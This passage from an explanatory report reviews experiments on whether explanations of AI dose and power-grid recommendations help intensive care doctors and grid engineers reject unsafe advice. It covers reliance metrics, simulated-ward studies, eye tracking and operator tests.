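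| How often it failed | Blackout in 30 of the 500 weeks | About 1 recommendation in 52 met one of four definitions of a hazardous dose |
| Known failure conditions | 18 of the 30 blackouts followed the loss of line 7 in strong wind | Very low pressure left untreated; high doses when pressure or accumulated fluid was already high |
| Not tested | Two faults at once; the new wind farm | Rapid fluid in heart failure or with fluid in the lungs |
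| What to do | If line 7 is out, use the simulator and ignore the ranking | Check the dose against the four limits and examine the patient |

Counts are better than a general statement that the system is "safe" or "robust" because they show the engineer how much testing supports each line. The page should omit the estimated policy values, because a doctor could easily mistake 99.5, or a survival probability of 0.8751, for her patient's chance of living.

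Operators should learn the page in training and be able to open it from the recommendation. When a listed condition applies, such as the loss of line 7, the screen should show the entry for that condition beside the recommendation. No study has tested this format with engineers or doctors.

The page also needs the policy's version number. Retraining the AI Clinician changed how often it recommended each dose. After any retraining, the developers would have to repeat the tests, because the old failure counts would come from a system the operator no longer uses.

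## Do explanations help operators accept good advice and reject bad advice?

A well-tested adviser will still sometimes be wrong, and the operator is the last safeguard when it is. The retrained AI Clinician still recommended a hazardous dose about once in 52 times. A doctor who always followed it would give every one of those doses, so she needs to reject its bad advice without ignoring the good advice that makes it useful. Explanations should help her do this by making bad advice easier to recognise.

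### What an experiment has to measure

Appropriate reliance means following correct advice and rejecting incorrect advice. Following incorrect advice is over-reliance, also called automation bias, and rejecting correct advice is under-reliance.

The rate at which people accept advice reveals little about any of these. Suppose an engineer receives 100 recommendations, of which 80 are right. Her decision is correct if she accepts right advice or rejects wrong advice:

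| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted (of 80) | 64 | 76 |
| Wrong advice accepted (of 20) | 6 | 14 |
| All advice accepted | 70 | 90 |
| Correct decisions | 78 | 82 |

With explanations, the operator makes four more correct decisions but follows more than twice as much wrong advice. If rejecting right advice requires some redispatch and following wrong advice can cause a blackout, the explanations have made the grid less safe. An experiment with only right advice would have measured the rise from 64 to 76 in right advice accepted, but not the rise in wrong advice followed.

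To test whether explanations help, an experiment needs to include both right and wrong advice. It also has to record what people would choose before showing them the advice, because an engineer who had already decided to reconfigure the substation isn't relying on a system that recommends it. Some of the advice must come without explanations so that researchers can tell what the explanations added.

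For doses and other numbers, researchers often measure influence with the weight of advice:

$$\mathrm{WoA} = \frac{\text{final decision} - \text{initial decision}}{\text{advice} - \text{initial decision}}$$

The weight a doctor gives to advice measures how far she moves toward it, from 0 if she ignores it to 1 if she adopts it. A doctor who planned 250 mL of fluid an hour, saw advice to give 50 and settled on 150 gave the advice a weight of 0.5. The weight doesn't measure whether she was right to change her plan.

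Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025), in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, add that missing comparison. They count any move towards the system's estimate as reliance (*R* = 1). They consider it justified (*E* = 1) if the system was closer to the truth than the person's first estimate:

$$R = 1 \;\text{ if }\; |\hat{y}_2 - \hat{y}_m| < |\hat{y}_1 - \hat{y}_m| \qquad\quad E = 1 \;\text{ if }\; |\hat{y}_m - y| < |\hat{y}_1 - y|$$

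Here *ŷ*₁ and *ŷ*₂ are the person's first and second estimates, *ŷ*<sub>m</sub> is the system's estimate and *y* is the true value. Reliance is appropriate when *R* equals *E*. The person over-relied if *R* is 1 and *E* is 0, and under-relied if *R* is 0 and *E* is 1.

This measure doesn't need a fixed line between right and wrong answers, but it can record over-reliance even when the advice makes a clinician's estimate more accurate. Suppose a clinician puts a pregnancy at 30 weeks, the system estimates 24 and the truth is 27.5. If she moves to 28 weeks, her error falls from 2.5 weeks to 0.5. The measure still records over-reliance, because the system's error of 3.5 weeks was larger than her original error.

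### Advice on doses, with and without reasons

In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, 86 intensive care doctors prescribed two drugs for patients shown on a computer screen. Each doctor worked through 16 of 24 cases under four conditions: no extra information, the doses other doctors had prescribed, an AI suggestion, and an AI suggestion with a simple display of feature importance.

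The AI's suggestions significantly changed doctors' prescriptions, but other doctors' doses had no significant effect. Adding feature importance explanations did not increase the AI's influence. Neither doctors' experience nor their attitude to AI predicted how they responded to it. Doctors who said the explanations were useful were no more likely to change their prescriptions because of them. This is a reason to distrust studies that only ask people whether they like an explanation.

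The paper describes the AI Clinician's 750 patient states, so the suggestions probably came from a version of that system. If so, this clinical experiment came closest to using real RL advice. But its four conditions varied the source of the information, not the safety of the advice. If feature importance led doctors to follow good suggestions more often and bad ones less often, the two effects could have cancelled out in the average.

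### Unsafe advice in a simulated ward

Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025), in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, tested unsafe advice directly. They put 38 intensive care doctors in a simulated ward with a patient mannequin, a vital signs monitor, a paper chart and a researcher playing the nurse. Each doctor saw six patients with sepsis and went through the same steps for each one:

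1. She examined the patient, prescribed fluid and vasopressor for the next hour, and said whether she wanted a senior or second opinion.
2. She saw the AI's doses on a large screen, with four explanations.
3. She prescribed again and could again ask for another opinion.
4. She said whether she would stop the AI's doses if a machine were about to give them automatically.

Four of the six recommendations were safe, and the other two were unsafe because the doses were far too low or too high. One unsafe recommendation sharply increased the vasopressor for a woman with infected, leaking heart valves, which could have pushed more fluid into her lungs.

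The researchers wrote the advice themselves instead of generating it with an RL system. They also wrote explanations of the kinds that an RL system could give: the difference in Q-value between the recommended doses and the alternatives, the predicted change in short-term mortality, the five most important inputs, and the three most influential training examples.

Doctors stopped 83 per cent of the unsafe recommendations and 29 per cent of the safe ones. The 92 per cent rejection rate for unsafe advice in the abstract includes cases where doctors asked for a senior opinion without stopping the dose. About 13 of the 76 unsafe recommendations would have gone ahead, about six of them without the doctor asking for help. Junior doctors asked for another opinion 70 per cent of the time, compared with 28 per cent for senior doctors.

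If doctors responded the same way to 5,200 recommendations from the retrained AI Clinician, about 100 would be hazardous, and the doctors would fail to stop 17 of them. They would also stop about 1,480 of the other 5,100. The real figures could well be worse. The doctors in the experiment had no deadline, and they may have stayed alert because a third of the advice was unsafe. Festor and colleagues also acknowledge that their extreme doses may have been easier to catch than ordinary mistakes.

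Doctors were sometimes influenced by advice they refused. The weight of advice did not differ significantly between safe and unsafe recommendations, but unsafe doses were usually further from the doctor's own, so the same weight could mean a larger change. On average, doctors changed vasopressor prescriptions by 0.08 micrograms per kilogram per minute after unsafe advice and 0.01 after safe advice, although they changed fluid prescriptions less after unsafe advice. In one scenario where unsafe advice clearly changed prescriptions, the change was not apparent among doctors who had not asked for a senior opinion, so a senior colleague might have corrected many of the altered doses.

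Pressure from a colleague could also lead doctors to accept unsafe advice. For one unsafe recommendation per doctor, the "nurse" made up to three scripted attempts to change the doctor's mind. Two of the 38 doctors, both junior, switched from stopping the unsafe doses to accepting them.

### Where the doctors looked

Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024), in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, report what 19 doctors looked at in the same simulated ward. These doctors were almost certainly among the 38 in Festor and colleagues' experiment. Festor and colleagues obtained usable gaze data from 19 doctors, 13 of them men, and the eye-tracking paper reports the same numbers, design and ethics approval, so the two papers should count as one experiment with 38 doctors.

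Only six of the 19 doctors with gaze data were senior, compared with about 15 of the other 19, so the eye-tracking results may not apply to experienced doctors.

The glasses recorded fixations, moments when the eyes rest on one place. The AI screen received an average of 962 fixations when the advice was unsafe and 704 when it was safe. The explanations received an average of 94 with unsafe advice and 75 with safe advice, but this difference was not statistically significant. Nagendran and colleagues conclude that the recommendation itself accounted for almost all the extra attention. But if those averages are per explanation, the four explanations together received 76 of the 258 extra fixations, or nearly 30 per cent. With only 19 doctors, the study could easily have missed a real increase in attention to the explanations.

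The doctors also did not look back more at the chart, monitor or mannequin after unsafe advice. They may already have known enough about the patient to see that the dose was wrong. Gaze data cannot confirm or rule this out, because a doctor can look at an explanation for a long time without using it, or understand it at a glance.

The experiment has two larger weaknesses as a test of explanations. Every recommendation came with all four explanations, so there was no comparison group without them. Each patient's explanations were also identical whether the advice was safe or unsafe. Nagendran and colleagues did this to keep the experiment simple and list it as a limitation. A doctor could have noticed that an explanation did not fit an unsafe dose, but the explanation contained no new sign of a problem.

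### Explanations that people don't open

In practice, users may see explanations only if they ask for them. Bolton, Wilson and colleagues (2025) tested this arrangement in *The impact of artificial intelligence-driven decision support on uncertain antimicrobial prescribing*. They asked 42 clinicians from 23 British hospitals to decide whether 12 patients could switch from intravenous to oral antibiotics. For some cases, the clinicians had only patient data and a national decision aid. For others, they also saw recommendations from an AI model and from a system that applied guidelines. The AI was a predictive model, not an RL system.

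Just over half of the clinicians opened an AI explanation at least once, but they opened one in only 9 per cent of the cases where they could, so explanations could have changed at most 9 per cent of those decisions. When clinicians did open one, explanations took up about a quarter of their time on the case.

When the AI was wrong, clinicians often kept their original decision, so they rejected some bad advice without reading the reasons for it. Across all cases, however, the recommendations made them less likely to switch patients to oral antibiotics. Half of the clinicians disagreed that the AI had changed their decisions. Some may have been right, but self-reports could miss a small shift towards caution that appears only when all their decisions are combined.

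### Wrong advice in diagnosis

In the largest test with clinicians, *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023), 457 American clinicians diagnosed patients with acute respiratory failure from written cases and chest X-rays. Image models, not RL systems, estimated the likelihood of pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease. Some models were systematically biased, for example towards diagnosing pneumonia in older patients. About half of the clinicians also saw heat maps of the X-ray areas that had influenced the model.

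| | Change in accuracy without heat maps | Change in accuracy with heat maps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

Clinicians' baseline accuracy was 73.0 per cent, and the bias lowered it by about 11 percentage points. The heat maps should have helped to expose the bias, because they marked areas that were irrelevant to the diagnosis, but they recovered only about two of those points. Even that difference could be due to chance, since the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from a loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2. A moderate benefit remains possible, but the heat maps clearly did not eliminate the harm caused by the bias.

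In a smaller but more detailed study by Nicolson and colleagues, nine sonographers and a trainee obstetrician estimated fetal age from 65 ultrasound images of the head. They first worked alone, then with a model's estimates at least a day later, and then with explanations as well after at least another day. The explanations matched parts of each image to parts of images the model had been trained on. The adviser was again an image model, and the researchers did not plant its errors.

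The clinicians' average error fell from 23.5 days to 15.7 with the model's estimates, and to 14.3 when they also saw explanations. Appropriate reliance rose from 65.8 to 69.2 per cent with explanations. Neither of the changes with explanations was significant, and practice may have contributed to them because every clinician saw the explanations last.

Individual results varied widely around these averages. With explanations, six clinicians improved and four got worse, and the changes in error ranged from a fall of 7.1 days to a rise of 4.6 days. The clinician who improved most went from agreeing with the model 49 per cent of the time to 98 per cent. Another, who wrote that the explanations "made me lose interest in what the algorithm thought", went from 97 per cent agreement to 69 per cent, and their error rose by 4.4 days.

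The model's average error was only 9.4 days, so copying it every time would have beaten the average clinician at every stage. In this task, an explanation could therefore help simply by persuading people to agree with the model, which is very different from helping a doctor recognise a dangerous dose. The clinicians also normally estimate age by measuring the head, and nobody had trained them to do it by eye.

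Unlike the intensive care doctors, these clinicians seemed to know whether explanations had helped them. Those who rated the explanations as helpful tended to improve more. But the researchers collected these ratings afterwards, and nothing recorded beforehand, including the clinicians' experience and views on AI, predicted who would benefit. A hospital therefore could not have used these findings to decide in advance who should see the explanations.

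The skin cancer diagnosis experiment with 89 dermatologists also used an RL adviser, but it compared two advisers rather than advice with and without explanations.

### A grid assistant that its user ignored

There is much less evidence from grids. Two 2022 papers, *Operator Insights and Usability Evaluation of Machine Learning Assistance for Power Grid* (Wenskovitch, Anderson and colleagues) and *A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations* (Wenskovitch, Jefferson and colleagues), appear to describe the same test at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States. Its only participant was a power systems research engineer who had worked for several utilities.

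The participant worked in a replica control room with a simulation of the standard 118-node grid. In each scenario, the loss of a line or transformer threatened to overload equipment or push voltages outside their limits. He solved seven scenarios both with and without ACAT, an early prototype that combines a neural network with a search for corrective actions. ACAT is not an RL system, and it displayed its list of actions as text. The researchers did not test different explanations.

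The engineer was slower with ACAT in four of the seven scenarios. In three of them, he worked with ACAT first and without it on a later day, so practice could explain the difference. In the fourth, he took 918 seconds with ACAT, even though he had already solved the problem without it in 468. He also checked the simulated grid more often in that scenario, apparently to verify the recommendation.

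In five scenarios, he rated his trust in ACAT at around 2 out of 5 and his trust in the written procedures at 3 or slightly more. He had good reasons to trust ACAT less. It identified equipment by node number, while operators use substation names. It recommended disconnecting customers too often, although he solved every scenario without disconnecting any. It also never suggested some common remedies, such as switching a line or starting an idle generator.

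Wenskovitch and colleagues describe his behaviour as disuse caused by technical and usability problems. But he used the tool appropriately when he rejected its unnecessary advice to disconnect customers. More persuasive explanations might have increased his trust and made his decisions worse. The researchers conclude that transparency may not be enough and that developers should also improve the recommendations.

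In a follow-up from the same laboratory, *Human-Centric Contingency Analysis Metrics for Evaluating Operator Performance and Trust*, Anderson, Jefferson and colleagues (2023) tested several operations engineering staff and scored each solution by the cost and risk of its control actions. Participants did at least as well with the tool as alone in 57 per cent of scenarios and worse in the other 43 per cent, so there is little sign that the tool helped. Participants with the tool outscored the tool alone in 83 per cent of scenarios, which suggests they improved on its advice rather than copying it.

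The evaluation of GridOptions with TenneT's operators cannot fill this gap, because it included no poor advice.

### When the "human" is a program

Some research on "human-AI teaming" involves no human participants. In *A Human-AI Teaming Framework for Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Voltage Regulation*, Akter and Nazaripouya (2026) train a deep RL agent to control batteries and capacitor banks on a simulated 13-node network. The "human-guidance module" that supervises the agent is a program they designed to imitate an operator.

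The module first simulates each action the agent proposes. If a voltage would leave its permitted range, the module tries switching a capacitor. If that is unavailable or not enough, it adjusts a battery's reactive power by an amount it calculates:

$$\Delta Q = \frac{\Delta V}{S}$$

where Δ*V* is the missing voltage and *S* is the rise in voltage for each extra unit of reactive power. If a voltage is 0.01 below its limit and each unit adds 0.0001, the module adds 100 units, up to the battery's capacity. It then changes the battery's active power if necessary.

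This may be a good way to make training safer. But the program checks every action equally thoroughly, never runs out of time and can't be persuaded by an explanation. Because it can't over-rely on the agent, the results are no evidence of how a tired engineer would respond to bad advice. A reader who saw only the title could easily assume that operators had taken part.

### What the experiments tested

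None of the experiments with people compared explanations from a working deep RL system with the same advice on its own:

| Experiment | Participants | Was the adviser an RL system? | Deliberately wrong advice | Advice also tested without explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* | 86 intensive care doctors | Probably, but without a neural policy | No | Yes |
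| Festor and colleagues and Nagendran and colleagues | 38 intensive care doctors, 19 with gaze data | No; the researchers wrote the advice | Yes | No |
| Bolton and colleagues | 42 clinicians | No | Yes | No; explanations were optional |
| Jabbour and colleagues | 457 clinicians | No | Yes | Yes |
| Nicolson and colleagues | 10 clinicians | No | No, only the model's own errors | Yes |
| Wenskovitch and colleagues | 1 engineer | No | No | The tool gave no separate explanations |

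### Why explanations might fail to protect people

These results may mean that explanations do not protect people from bad advice. The experiment by Jabbour and colleagues is the best evidence for this, because it compared responses to wrong advice with and without explanations that pointed to the fault.

Research on prescribing antidepressants suggests the same. In *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*, Jacobs and colleagues (2021) gave clinicians written patient cases with a correct recommendation, an incorrect one or none. The incorrect recommendation was the drug that five experts had scored lowest in advance. According to Nagendran and colleagues, explanations did not stop clinicians from following the incorrect recommendations.

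People may treat the mere presence of an explanation as a sign that the advice is good. Nagendran and colleagues cite an experiment by Shafti and colleagues in which AI advice influenced non-clinicians more when it came with an explanation, but the quality of the explanation made no apparent difference. In *Fool Me Once?*, participants also spent no extra time on cases with incorrect explanations.

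### Were the explanations good enough?

Another interpretation is that researchers have mostly tested poor explanations. An explanation can expose a mistake only if it tends to look different when the advice is wrong. Suppose 10 of 100 recommendations are wrong, and a doctor becomes suspicious whenever an explanation looks implausible:

| | Explanation looks implausible | Share of those recommendations that are wrong |
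|---|---|---|
| Explanations unrelated to errors | 9 of 90 right, 1 of 10 wrong | 10% |
| Explanations that often reveal errors | 9 of 90 right, 7 of 10 wrong | 44% |

Even a careful doctor learns nothing from the first kind of explanation, because the advice that comes with it is wrong a tenth of the time, the same rate as for all the advice. The identical explanations in the simulated ward were close to this kind, so their failure to protect doctors from bad advice is weak evidence against explanations in general.

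Some results suggest that better explanations could help. In the study of reasoning cues, a flag about heart valve disease prompted most of the doctors who saw it to check further. *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals’ comprehension* found that people without medical training made more accurate decisions about radiology reports when they saw explanations. But the reported result combines correct and incorrect AI predictions, so it doesn't show that explanations helped people catch the incorrect ones. Non-experts may also have more to learn from an explanation than doctors. Nicolson and colleagues cite an X-ray experiment in which explanations helped people who didn't specialize in the task but did not significantly help specialists.

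How a screen presents an explanation may also matter. Nicolson and colleagues cite research in which people relied less on wrong advice when the design made them think about the explanation. Grid operators could learn more from a simulation of the recommended action than from a feature chart, because the simulation would show whether the action overloads a neighbouring line. The experiments above did not test this with engineers.

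This interpretation is plausible, but its defenders could use it to dismiss any negative result by saying the explanation wasn't good enough. They need to state before an experiment what counts as a good explanation. In Jabbour and colleagues' study, the heat maps marked the wrong areas when the model was biased, but they still gave little protection against its bad advice.

### Is reliance the right thing to measure?

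Some evidence suggests that whether people accept or reject advice is too simple a measure. Doctors disagree about the best dose for sepsis, so researchers can label extreme advice as wrong but cannot say whether a moderate change was an improvement. Half of the clinicians who tried the AI Clinician Explorer negotiated with its advice rather than simply accepting or rejecting it. In the simulated ward, junior doctors stopped slightly fewer unsafe doses than senior doctors but asked for help more often. If those requests count as a safeguard, juniors dealt with 94 per cent of the unsafe doses and seniors with 91 per cent, which is practically the same.

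How much people rely on AI advice can also depend on how they are tested. Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety critical settings* describes a study in which 450 nursing students and 12 nurses used AI to judge which patients would need urgent care. The researchers argue that such tests should include good, mediocre and poor AI performance. Measuring reliance only on obviously wrong advice would not predict how people handle advice that is slightly wrong.

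These are good reasons to measure other outcomes as well as reliance. Reliance is still worth measuring because, if a company presents explanations as protection against bad advice, counting the people who still follow bad advice tests that claim directly. In a grid simulator, researchers can also calculate the overloads and lost energy that result from each decision, so they can tell whether a compromise between the operator's choice and the AI's worked. In a simulated sepsis ward, they can count clearly dangerous doses, but they can't learn from a mannequin whether a compromise between the doctor's dose and the AI's would have helped the patient.
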